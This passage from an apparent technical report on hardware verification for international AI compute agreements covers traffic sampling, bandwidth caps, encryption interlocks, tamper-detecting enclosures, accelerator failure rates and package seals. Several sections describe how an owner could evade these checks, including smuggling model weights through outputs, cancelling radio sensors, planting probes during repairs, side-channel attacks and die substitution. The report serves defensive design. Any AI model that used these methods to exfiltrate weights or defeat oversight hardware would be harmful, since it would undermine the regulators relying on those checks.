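Randomly checking outgoing records works well for catching large-scale cheating but poorly for catching a single theft. The hall would send out about 1.26 million terabytes in a year. If the owner hid a one-terabyte model in that traffic, 3,200 random checks would have about a 1 in 400 chance of finding any of it, assuming records of equal size. The verifier would need nearly four million checks for a 95% chance, or some way to pick out suspicious records.

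An owner could also hide data inside genuine answers. Because of rounding differences, a repeated computation may not match the original exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At full output, 200,000 accelerators could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would close this gap, and they cite recent progress towards it.

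Commitments can also reveal more than the prover intends. If each hash covers one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier can hash every token in the model's vocabulary, which might have 200,000 entries, and see which hash matches. Hashing many tokens together prevents this, but then each check requires the prover to reproduce more work.

The fastest links carry too much data to keep all the originals. At full speed, the NVLink traffic of one Rubin rack would fill the hall's yearly archive in a little over three hours, even counting each transfer only once. Harack and colleagues consider recording every link inside a pod impractical and would instead record what enters and leaves the pod. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose keeping random samples, which would allow taps on individual accelerators. They warn that taps farther out capture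 less of the computation and may be less useful for verification.

**Capping bandwidth** requires no knowledge of the data, but it proves only that no more than a certain amount crossed the link in a given time. That is of little use at a hall's uplink. A cap of 40 gigabytes a second, just enough for the hall described above to serve its users, would allow a one-terabyte model to be copied out in 25 seconds.

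A cap makes more sense between racks. By the same estimate, 72 accelerators need only about 30 megabytes a second to send answers to users, while a Rubin rack's network can carry a million times as much. With a cap of one gigabyte a second, the rack could still serve users, but exchanging a terabyte of training updates would take almost 17 minutes, which would make ordinary training across racks very slow. The cap would not stop training methods that exchange updates rarely, and it would prevent legitimate uses that spread one model over several racks.

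### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne's interlock could apply any of these treatments. It sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. In the full version, traffic passes through it as follows:

1. Encrypted data arrives from another accelerator. The interlock decrypts it and checks that it is authentic.
2. The Guarantee Processor inspects the data, records it or blocks it, depending on the rule.
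3. The accelerator receives the data and does its work.
4. The results return through the interlock, which encrypts them so that only approved receivers can read them.

The verifier does not need to trust the accelerator's internal design, which its manufacturer may want to keep secret. The interlock also shows how data moves between accelerators. This matters because each accelerator in a large training run, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

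The main drawback of an interlock is that it has to keep up with the speed of its link. Between the H100 and Rubin, NVLink became more than three times as fast and memory more than six times as fast. Designers could put the interlock on the accelerator die, on a small chip beside it, in the memory or in a separate relay on the network. The closer it is to the die, the more data it has to handle and the less delay it can add.

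Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to reduce the interlock's processing load. The interlock could read data from a buffer while other circuits handle the encryption, or it could authenticate an unpredictable sample of the traffic. The second option requires much less processing but gives only partial assurance.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Interlocks can protect data between accelerators only if they agree on keys. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, every device has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which it needs to read the message. Because this kind of encryption is slow, the devices use it only to exchange faster session keys. The protocol has seven steps:

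1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each Guarantee Processor reads this map and lists the devices it has to send to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an external governance system that approves the connections or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
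5. It encrypts the session key with each approved receiver's public key and sends it to them.
6. The receivers decrypt the session key and, if the rules require it, check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The third step determines how much control the protocol gives a regulator. An external system checks every cluster before it starts work, and can refuse it or limit its bandwidth and duration. A local table works without an outside connection, but the regulator doesn't learn which clusters the owner forms. Somebody also has to compile the table honestly. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that others can compare the lists.

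Each device uses one session key for everything it sends, because AI workloads often send the same data to many receivers. A rack of 72 accelerators then needs 72 session keys, whereas a separate key for every sender-receiver pair would require 5,112. However, an attacker who breaks into one accelerator gets the session key of every device that sends to it, and can use those keys to read or forge what the same devices send to anyone else. If all 72 accelerators communicate with each other, breaking into the weakest package exposes the keys to all of the rack's NVLink traffic.

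To make forgery harder, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent. This would expose forged messages but would not stop an attacker from reading genuine ones. The protocol encrypts with AES-GCM, which combines each message with a number, and it must be engineered so that this number never repeats under the same key. A single repeat could let an attacker work out secret key material.

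### How much computation encryption needs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing the arithmetic it needs with what an H100 can do. AES with a 256-bit key puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, making 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit integer operations a second, so the share needed to encrypt all NVLink traffic is:

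(900 × 10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

The same calculation gives about 11% for memory at 3 terabytes a second. For PCIe, the report prints the memory bandwidth in the formula by mistake, but its answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.

Repeating the estimate for Rubin shows how rough it is. Nvidia's datasheet lists only 2.5 × 10^14 eight-bit integer operations a second for Rubin, about an eighth of the H100's rate. By that measure, encrypting NVLink would take 90% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting memory would take almost six times its capacity. Using Rubin's eight-bit floating-point rate, which is 70 times higher, would lower the shares to about 1.3% and 8%, but AES needs integer and bitwise operations, which floating-point units don't provide.

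The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the overhead on a new chip. Comparing links is more reliable, because the work grows with the number of bytes. Encrypting Rubin's memory traffic takes 6.4 times as much work as encrypting its NVLink traffic, which favours a boundary that keeps the memory inside.

In practice, designers would use dedicated circuits. AES-GCM suits them because they can do most of the computation before the data arrives and then combine the result with the data almost instantly.

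### What current accelerators encrypt

Nvidia has extended encryption to more links with each generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts PCIe traffic to the host but not NVLink or memory, so H100s must exchange protected data through the host. Blackwell added NVLink encryption. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia advertises one protected environment covering all 72 accelerators, the 36 host processors and the NVLink connections between the accelerators.

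These features protect a customer's data from the machine's operator, but in governed compute the owner may be both customer and operator. The owner's software then controls what is sent over the encrypted links, and the encryption does not restrict it. To enforce a connection limit, governance hardware would also have to control the keys, as in the cluster protocol.

The best measurements of the performance overhead come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compares the same workloads on a server with eight B200 accelerators with Nvidia's protection on and off.

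| What they measured | Effect of turning protection on |
|---|---|
| Large NVLink transfers | 11–18% less bandwidth |
| Small NVLink writes | Delay rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds |
| Training, two of three tests | 11% and 13% slower |
| Training, third test, with eight-bit arithmetic | 24% slower |
| Running a large model for users, well configured | About 1.5–3% less output |
| Running a model on one accelerator, unmodified software | 34–39% less output |

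The accelerators' arithmetic hardly slowed. Training slowed because the accelerators constantly exchange results over NVLink. The large slowdown on a single accelerator came from software that waited for encrypted transfers to finish, and after Asad and Grunseid modified that software, the typical slowdown fell below 1%.

The host bus is a more serious bottleneck. Encrypted PCIe transfers reached only about 10 gigabytes a second, because the current software uses a single host processor core to encrypt each accelerator's traffic. This limit slows model loading but hardly matters once the model is in the accelerator's memory. The host also holds a key to the link because it encrypts this traffic, so a boundary around the accelerator package protects only one end.

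Nvidia's protected mode handles links between servers less well, because it blocks the network card's direct access to an accelerator's memory. Data has to go from the accelerator to its host, across the network to another host, and then to the second accelerator, passing through the slow encrypted PCIe path at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on training across servers. They expect an emerging standard, TDISP, to restore the direct route by admitting network cards to the protected environment, once the hardware supports it.

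Alternatively, if the boundary is around the server, data could travel unencrypted from the accelerator to a network card inside the same enclosure, and the card could encrypt it on the way out. Petrie and Aarne note that modern network cards already have encryption circuits and can run at up to 800 gigabits a second. In a Rubin rack, the designer would still have to encrypt the NVLink traffic that leaves each server.

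## How the size of a boundary affects detection and repair

A large boundary leaves less data to encrypt, but it is not always easier to protect physically. Making an enclosure larger changes four things at once:

- how much wall and how many openings somebody has to protect;
- how strongly a break-in disturbs whatever the sensors measure;
- how many accelerators an attacker reaches by breaking in once;
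- how often a repair requires opening the enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne list surface area, exposure and repairs as drawbacks of large enclosures. The numbers clearly show that repairs are a drawback, but the effects of surface area and exposure are more mixed.

### Wall area and openings

Published dimensions give a rough estimate of the wall area each accelerator needs. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested sensors in a Dell rack server measuring 45 by 76 by 9 centimetres. The table uses that chassis for a server with four accelerators and 18 stacked chassis for a rack. The package dimensions are assumed.

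| Enclosure | Size in centimetres | Wall area | Wall per accelerator | Wall for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 8 × 8 × 0.5 | 0.014 m² | 0.014 m² | 1,400 m² |
| Server | 45 × 76 × 9 | 0.90 m² | 0.23 m² | 22,500 m² |
| Rack | 45 × 76 × 162 | 4.6 m² | 0.064 m² | 6,400 m² |

Server enclosures need the most wall area per accelerator. About three-quarters of a server's surface is lid and base, and most of that is no longer on the outside when servers are stacked in a rack. A real rack also holds switches and power equipment, but an extra half metre of height would raise its wall area only to about 0.08 square metres per accelerator. A single large enclosure has more room for flaws, as Petrie and Aarne point out, but across a whole fleet, sealing racks takes less than a third of the wall area that sealing servers does.

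Sealing a whole rack can require fewer openings than sealing each server separately. A liquid-cooled server like the GB200 tray needs at least nine openings: two for coolant, four for network cards, and one each for power, NVLink and management. Eighteen separately sealed servers therefore need at least 162. A single seal around the rack could reduce this to 76, of which 72 are for network cables. A package takes in power and data through contacts on its underside, and coolant crosses its boundary only if the boundary encloses the cooling plate.

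Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to make the cooling openings safer. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop through an exchanger in the wall. Air could flow through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, while radio sensors inside detect changes in the foam's shape. Both need space, which is easier to find in a rack than around a chip.

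### What sensors have detected at three sizes

**Around a board**, the usual sensor is a mesh. *B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) describes a battery-free design that encloses a device in an envelope containing a fine mesh of electrodes. When the device starts, a circuit inside checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits and measures the capacitance between electrodes (how much electric charge they can hold). Small manufacturing differences make these measurements unique to each envelope, and the circuit turns them into a key that decrypts the device's firmware. Damage to the envelope changes the key, so the firmware cannot be decrypted.

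In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), Immler, Obermaier and colleagues made 115 mesh covers, each 14 centimetres square, and drilled into several of them. They estimate that a hole 0.3 millimetres wide changes at least 23 of the 128 measurements used to derive the key. Temperatures between −20 and 60 °C typically change fewer than five. That difference should keep false alarms rare, although the group tested the effect of temperature on only three covers.

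Repairs make a hole harder to detect. After the group drilled a 5-millimetre hole and reconnected the cut electrodes with very thin copper wire, 18 measurements were still wrong. After a similar repair to a 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight were wrong, few enough that an attacker might be able to compute the missing part of the key. A separate check on the total capacitance still revealed both attacks.

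The smallest hole a mesh can detect depends on the spacing of its electrodes, so a larger mesh can be just as sensitive. But it would take about 46 covers of this size to enclose the Dell chassis and 235 to enclose the stack of 18. If each cover had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the stack would have a 21% chance of at least one. If the tamper response permanently disables hardware, a single false alarm could destroy 72 working accelerators.

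Staat and colleagues used radio signals to detect tampering inside a server. One antenna sends signals at 2 to 9 gigahertz, and another records how they arrive after bouncing around the metal case. An alarm goes off if the pattern differs too much from a reference recorded at installation. In a ten-day test, a robot pushed a needle 1 millimetre thick and 40 millimetres deep through holes in the lid while the server ran under a changing load.

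With the alarm threshold set just high enough to avoid any false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108. But the team chose the threshold from the same ten days of data, so the absence of false alarms may not hold over a year in service. The antennas also covered all 117 positions well. About 50 other usable holes were in a region where the needle hardly affected the signal, and the underside of the circuit board would probably be a blind spot too.

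Moving parts also make tampering harder to detect. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, repeated the experiment in a desktop computer with a thinner needle, a much narrower band of frequencies and a panel of 64 adjustable reflectors inside the case. With the reflectors set at random and the fan off, the system missed 24% of insertions on average. Switching the fan on caused false alarms in 83% of normal readings, and raising the threshold to prevent them made the system miss 77% of insertions. Tuning the reflectors to cancel the fan's effect reduced missed insertions to 23%.

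The reflectors also help against an attacker who knows exactly how a needle changes the signal and transmits another signal to cancel the change. Staat and colleagues assumed that nobody could predict the needle's effect. That assumption is weaker for governed compute, where an owner may have thousands of identical servers to practise on. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues showed that secret reflector settings make cancellation much less reliable. At the best frequencies, the system missed fewer than 10% of the insertions an attacker tried to hide.

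**In a room**, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, took a radio fingerprint of a steel container 6 metres long that held empty drums. They designed the method for stored nuclear warheads and mention data centres as another use. It works as follows:

1. The verifier visits once, installs 20 rotating mirrors and seals the room.
2. The verifier records the radio response to a secret list of mirror positions.
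3. From then on, the verifier sends positions from the list at short intervals, mixed with decoys.
4. The owner has to set the mirrors and return the measured response within a short time.
5. The verifier compares the response with the recorded one and never uses that position again.

The verifier does not have to trust the owner's sensors or network, because the room produces the right answer. Moving a drum by about 1 millimetre changed the response by an amount more than three standard deviations above the average variation over four weeks. If that variation follows a normal distribution, about one reading in 740 would exceed a three-standard-deviation limit even without tampering. With one check a minute, that is about two false alarms a day, so a verifier would need to wait for several readings above the limit in a row or set a higher limit.

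An owner could also train a model to predict the responses. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that defeating 20 mirrors would take about 11 million measurements, or eight weeks of continuous recording. A treaty would need to last much longer than that. Adding mirrors would increase the number of measurements needed, and the verifier could return to change the room and record new responses.

| | Mesh cover | Radio in a server | Radio in a room |
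|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Immler and colleagues | Staat and colleagues | Tobisch and colleagues |
| Enclosure | 14 × 14 cm cover | 45 × 76 × 9 cm | 6 × 2.2 × 2.1 m |
| Small intrusion detected | Hole 0.3 mm wide | Needle 1 mm thick, 40 mm deep | Steel drum moved 1 mm |
| Conditions | −20 to 60 °C | Running server, ten days | Undisturbed room, four weeks |
| False alarms | Heat and cold usually upset fewer than 5 of 128 measurements | None in the test at the chosen threshold | About 1 in 740 readings, if variation is normal |

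Each team measured a different intrusion, so these tests do not show that sensitivity falls steadily with size. A system that detects a tiny movement of a drum, which is a large metal object, might not detect a needle or a missing chip. The boundaries differ more clearly in how much legitimate movement the sensor must filter out. A sealed board has almost none, a server may have fans, and a working hall also has people and equipment moving. The container was still, so its results apply better to stored accelerators than to a hall in use.

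### How many accelerators one breach exposes

Suppose an owner of 100,000 accelerators secretly removes 1,000 of them. Depending on the tamper boundary, the owner must open 1,000 packages, 250 four-chip servers or 14 racks. If inspectors check a random 10% of the enclosures and every breach leaves a visible mark, the chance of catching the owner is 1 − 0.9^*n*, where *n* is the number of enclosures opened.

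| Boundary | Enclosures opened | Inspections needed to check 10% | Chance of detection | Chance with only 139 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1,000 | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 75% |
| Server | 250 | 2,500 | Almost 100% | 75% |
| Rack | 14 | 139 | 77% | 77% |

The owner has opened about 1% of the enclosures in every case, so inspectors who check 139 at random will find about the same number of broken seals whatever size the enclosures are. Smaller enclosures improve detection only if inspectors can check many more of them. That may be practical for seals on the fronts of servers, but checking a package usually means taking a server out and opening it.

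Detection depends less on reliable seals when enclosures are smaller. If only half of all breaches leave a mark that inspectors recognise, checking 10% of racks catches the owner 51% of the time, while checking 10% of servers almost certainly catches the owner, because the owner has to open 250 of them.

The size of the enclosure hardly matters when an attacker needs very little. Someone who wants one signing key to fake a location check has to open only one enclosure at any level, and inspecting 10% of the enclosures gives a 10% chance of finding the opened one.

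Large enclosures can make an attack more expensive to develop if tampering destroys everything inside. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at $3.1 million for a large cloud company. At that price, 50 failed attempts on sealed racks would cost $155 million, while 50 on single packages would cost about $2 million. Attackers could save money by practising on enclosures filled with broken hardware. A false alarm could also destroy a $3.1 million rack, at the owner's expense.

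### How often accelerators fail

The failure rate determines how long an enclosure can stay closed, but estimates vary with what counts as a failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or about 22 a year per 100 GPUs. Only two of the 17 involved a GPU dropping off its host, which would be 2.6 a year per 100 GPUs. With so few events, the true rate of these dropouts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 9.5 a year per 100 GPUs.

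Problems with GPUs or their memory interrupted Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3.1 220 times on about 16,000 GPUs. That is about 9 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, although some of those GPUs may have needed only a restart. Operators can often clear an error without touching the hardware. On the Delta cluster, for example, they reset the whole machine after a GPU error, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025). A sealed enclosure should therefore let operators restart the equipment from outside.

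If each accelerator has a yearly failure rate *f* and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* accelerators in an enclosure survive the year is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table also shows how many failed accelerators the owner of a 72-accelerator rack must be able to tolerate to have a 95% chance of never having to open the rack. The 5% rate is an illustrative value between the two estimates.

| Yearly failure rate | One chip survives a year | All 4 survive | All 72 survive | Spares needed for one year | Spares needed for four years |
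|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 97% | 90% | 15% | 4 | 12 |
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 2.5% | 7 | 19 |
| 9% | 91% | 69% | 0.1% | 11 | 29 |

Four years is a reasonable target for how long a rack should stay sealed. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. To keep a rack sealed for four years, its owner would have to accept losing a sixth of its accelerators at the lowest failure rate and 40% at the highest. Few owners would voluntarily accept losing 40%.

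A rack could use its spares from the start, running all 72 accelerators and continuing with fewer as they fail, if the software can handle it. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Some owners already reserve capacity for failures, as *SIGMA* (2025) describes for a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators.

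The assumption of independent failures is probably wrong. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator for planning spare capacity, cites evidence that systematic failures are far more common than random ones. Failures would then cluster in certain racks, so more racks would get through the year without a fault than the table shows, but the worst racks would need more spares.

Testing machines before sealing the enclosure should help. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model's developers reduced their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring faults. They also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. A designer could run every rack for several weeks before closing the enclosure and remove any machine that fails.

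A larger boundary encloses more parts besides accelerators that may need repair. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches at Alibaba fail each month, so a rack with 72 such links would have a failure about every two years. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the copper connections behind the GB200 rack were still unreliable after long testing, and that operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. These connections run between servers, so repairing them would break the seal on a rack but not on a server or package. Chu, Patel and Nishball report in *Vera Rubin* (2026) that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin servers have no internal cables, which may remove one source of faults at the server level.

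### Repairing hardware without losing the seal

At the 9% rate, 9,000 of an owner's 100,000 accelerators would fail each year. If the seals are on packages, technicians can replace the boards that hold the packages without breaking any seal. The verifier then has to account for 9,000 sealed units leaving service every year, because an owner could report a stolen accelerator as a broken one. Collecting the failed units would prevent this.

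Replacing whole servers wastes more hardware. About 7,900 of the 25,000 servers would have at least one failure in the year. If nobody may reopen them, the owner would discard about 22,400 working accelerators along with the 9,000 broken ones. Replacing whole racks would be infeasible because almost every rack would have a failure.

Supervised repairs are the obvious alternative. If technicians opened a rack after each accelerator failure, they would open each rack about once every eight weeks, and a verifier would have to attend 173 openings a week across the fleet. With 11 spares in each rack, most repairs could wait for a yearly service, which would require about 27 visits a week. Waiting for a verifier would add to existing delays. *SIGMA* names the schedules of outside repair services as the main limit on repair time, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that many of IBM's hardware failures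 require the vendor. Opening a rack can also stop work on healthy accelerators. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* explains that problems in systems like the NVL72 can affect several linked servers at once.

Failures also complicate remote monitoring. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that the verifier can investigate any that stop. With 9,000 failures a year, about 25 accelerators would stop signaling every day for ordinary reasons, and a covert attacker could hide a few thefts among them unless someone examined each one. A monitor for the whole rack, separate from the accelerators, could keep reporting when one of them failed.

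The choice of sensor determines whether a supervised repair is possible. Immler and colleagues designed their covers so that removing one destroys it, so even the legitimate owner cannot service the device. This suits a package or a small board that the owner can afford to discard. Radio sensing suits a server or rack better because technicians can open the case, make the repair and record a new reference measurement. The verifier has to inspect the interior before the enclosure closes and control the recording. Otherwise, an owner could install a probe during a genuine repair, and the new reference would include it, so the sensor would not detect it.

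## The accelerator package as the boundary

A seal on each package would survive most repairs and would be the smallest enclosure that holds both an accelerator and its memory. Today's packages have no such seal, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) criticises trusted execution hardware in general as insecure against physical attack.

### What the package contains

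A modern accelerator package has three main layers. The bottom layer is the substrate, a small circuit board of organic material or glass with electrical contacts on its underside. The interposer sits on the substrate, and the compute dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on the interposer. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging because it is halfway between placing dies on a flat board and stacking them. Tiny solder bumps join the dies to the interposer, and vertical connections through the interposer carry power and signals between the dies and the substrate. An article on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, also lists small silicon bridges and silicon capacitors as parts of such a system.

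A metal lid may cover the dies, or the cold plate that removes their heat may press against the bare silicon. The dies usually face down towards the interposer, so the back of each die is nearest the cold plate.

A package seal would enclose the keys and fuses on the die, the security processors, the counters and everything in HBM, including the model's weights. It would also enclose the wiring between the compute dies and the memory, so the designer would not need to encrypt the accelerator's fastest link. The power regulators, the clock source and often the firmware store would stay outside, and every external link would cross the seal.

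The case for putting the tamper boundary at the accelerator package rests on three partly true claims: a factory can apply the seal early in the supply chain, the seal stays with the chip, and altering the logic inside takes laboratory equipment.

### Sealing at the factory

An early seal would protect the chip during shipping, storage and server assembly, before anyone could seal a server or a rack. It could also give inspectors fewer places to watch. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips on processes below 14 nanometres as of 2023.

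But those plants make dies, which other companies may then assemble into sealed packages, test and deliver. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip along the way. Most contract packaging and testing companies were outside the United States in 2023, according to *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023), so a US regulator would have to rely on foreign plants to apply the seal. A seal applied at the end of assembly gives no protection against earlier tampering.

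Putting the governance logic on the accelerator die removes part of this problem. The factory prints both with the same set of masks, so a dishonest supplier cannot divert accelerators before the governance logic goes in, as Petrie and Aarne point out. A supplier could still divert packages before they are sealed.

The early start also makes this boundary slow to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins work to displace older chips in frontier development. Such hardware cannot be added to existing accelerators.

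### Moving with the chip

A seal on the accelerator package stays with the accelerator even if a smuggler removes the board from a sealed server. However, a smuggler may have no reason to open the package, so the seal helps only if it protects something that can stop the chip from working, such as a licence check.

A seal on the package has to work after months in a crate without power. Active sensors would need a battery, and there is little room for one in a package half a centimetre thick. If the battery is on the board, an attacker can disconnect it. The designer could treat a loss of battery power as an attack, but then a flat battery would disable a working accelerator.

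A seal that generates a key from its own electrical properties, like the mesh covers that Immler and colleagues tested, needs no battery. Petrie and Aarne see two difficulties with using one on an accelerator package. Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks. The key must also unlock something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware, and an attacker who obtained one unlocked copy, perhaps from a manufacturer's employee, might be able to use it on every stolen chip.

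Petrie and Aarne describe more permanent responses to tampering. Capacitors could discharge a damaging voltage into critical circuits, which would suit a device added after manufacture. The die could also contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that a high voltage closes permanently. It would work only while most of them were open. This damage would be harder to undo, but only the die's designer could add the antifuses. A more experimental option is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

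### The tools an attacker needs

An attacker needs a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale, to change the logic on a finished die. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that accelerators made on processes below 7 nanometres have features too small for the most common of these machines. Ansari accepts that state laboratories could make such edits but considers it economically implausible for them to edit thousands of chips one at a time.

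This argument is good when the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip, as with removing a licence check. It is much weaker when one success is enough, because opening a single package could yield a copy of a model, a secret shared by a whole product line, or a design flaw that attackers can then exploit without opening anything.

An attacker could also avoid the die's smallest features by probing the interposer, where the wiring is generally coarser than on the compute die, to read data on its way to memory. Other attacks don't require opening the package. An attacker can work out a secret key by measuring the chip's power use or radio emissions while it handles the key, or can disturb the supply voltage during a check. According to Ansari, well-funded groups could do both with commercially available equipment. A stronger package would not stop either attack, so the die needs its own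 defences, such as circuits that detect voltage disturbances.

### Dies from different makers

A package seal also relies on every component being trustworthy when the package is sealed, which is harder to establish for several dies than for one. Separate companies already supply the memory stacks, and Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, expect designers to combine dies from more and more suppliers, some of them untrustworthy.

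A malicious die inside the seal could read or alter its neighbours' data. Williams and colleagues describe an attack in which a die abuses the protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across a processor. The die requests exclusive control of another program's memory, collects the replies and then writes false data. Every message is valid under the protocol, so the system shows no sign of an attack.

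An assembler could also swap one die for another. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the Guarantee Processor could be a separate die in the package, but replacing it with a lookalike that approved every workload would defeat the governance function before the package was sealed. Cankaya and colleagues include such substitution among the attacks that nobody can patch once the hardware is in use. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single method of checking chip production gives enough protection. They recommend that neutral bodies carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

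**A trusted interposer** is one way to limit what a bad die can do. Most interposers are passive, containing only wires. An active interposer also contains logic, and since the dies communicate through it, it can check their traffic. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) proposed putting all the security features in the active interposer. It argued against a separate security die because that die would become a bottleneck and give the designer a second component to manufacture in a trusted plant.

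In the version Williams and colleagues review, a monitor sits between each die and the interposer's network. It checks the sender, memory address and type of each request against a table of permissions, and blocks any request the table does not allow. It can also prevent a die from writing particular values, such as secret keys, to shared memory. The interposer labels each message with its sender, so one die cannot send messages under another's identity.

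The measured overheads are low. On a design with 64 processor cores, checking protocol messages slowed standard benchmarks by about 4% on average. The whole secured design used 3.2% less power than an unsecured one with a passive interposer, because moving other circuits into the interposer saved more power than the security features used. The logic took up 2.68% of the interposer. Manufacturers can make active interposers on old processes, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, so a country that cannot make advanced accelerators might still be able to make the component it has to trust.

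These results are hard to apply to accelerators. The benchmarks ran on ordinary processor cores. An accelerator exchanges terabytes of data per second with its memory, and a monitor on that path would have to keep up with that traffic. The permissions also restrict only where data may go, so a compute die could still train a forbidden model entirely within its own memory.

**Authentication between dies** addresses substitution more directly. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) lets dies prove their identity without revealing their secret signatures and without a dedicated security die, but it still relies on one die for the final decision. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) shares the decision among several dies, which check one another and then the rest. If a die fails the check, a different group repeats it over other wires where possible, to distinguish a false die from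 a broken connection. The circuits added as little as 0.48% to the chip area, and a check took less than a microsecond.

The wiring can also serve as a fingerprint. In Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman's *InterPUF* (2026), two signals race along different routes through the interposer, and tiny manufacturing variations determine which arrives first. The results of many races form a pattern distinctive to each interposer. A hidden circuit added to a route would slow its signal and could change the pattern. The design adds 0.23% to the interposer's area. In simulation, its responses were 98% reliable, and machine-learning attacks predicted them no better than chance. However, it needs an interposer with programmable routes, and these are still mostly a research subject.

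Neither *AuthenTree* nor *InterPUF* tries to detect a genuine die that its maker designed to misbehave. Such a die has the right identity and passes every test.

Physical checks can test for changes to the circuits. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes a check that uses the power wiring all the dies share. One trusted die switches its own circuits on and off at chosen frequencies and measures the resulting voltage changes. An extra circuit in a neighbouring die or in the interposer alters the response, even if the circuit is inactive. The method detected hidden circuits and interposer tampering on a commercial multi-die chip with reprogrammable logic.

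The method compares each measurement with a reference from a package that the verifier believes to be genuine. If an assembler swaps a die before the verifier takes the reference, the reference will include the false die. The verifier therefore has to be at the factory or trust someone who was.

### Heat under the cold plate

A protective layer under the cold plate of a Blackwell GPU would have to let up to 1,200 watts through. If heat flows evenly, the temperature difference across a layer is:

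Δ*T* = *P* × *t* ÷ (*k* × *A*)

Here *P* is the power, *t* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. The table assumes that all 1,200 watts pass through two compute dies with a combined area of 16 square centimetres, and uses typical conductivities.

| Material | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | Rise across 0.1 mm | Rise across 0.01 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic film | 0.2 | 375 °C | 38 °C |
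| Thermal paste | 5 | 15 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Silicon | 120 | 0.6 °C | 0.06 °C |
| Copper | 400 | 0.2 °C | 0.02 °C |

Flexible mesh sensors are commonly built on plastic film, but a layer of it as thick as a sheet of paper would trap enough heat to destroy the accelerator. Even a film a tenth as thick would use up much of the margin between the coolant's temperature and the highest temperature the silicon can tolerate. Silicon and copper conduct heat well enough, but a sensor also needs insulation between its wires, and every extra layer adds a joint that impedes heat. A workable sensor would probably have to be part of the die or the lid, which again requires the manufacturer's help. The temperature difference across these layers grows in proportion to power, so higher-power chips will make the problem worse.

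The designer could leave the top uncovered and put sensors only around the sides and underside. That would expose the back of the dies, which participants in an NII Shonan Meeting on hardware security discussed as an emerging target for attacks. A laser can reach the transistors from there without passing through the wiring on the front. Alternatively, the enclosure could include the cold plate, making it closer in size to a board enclosure.

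### Embedded off-switches: protection without an enclosure

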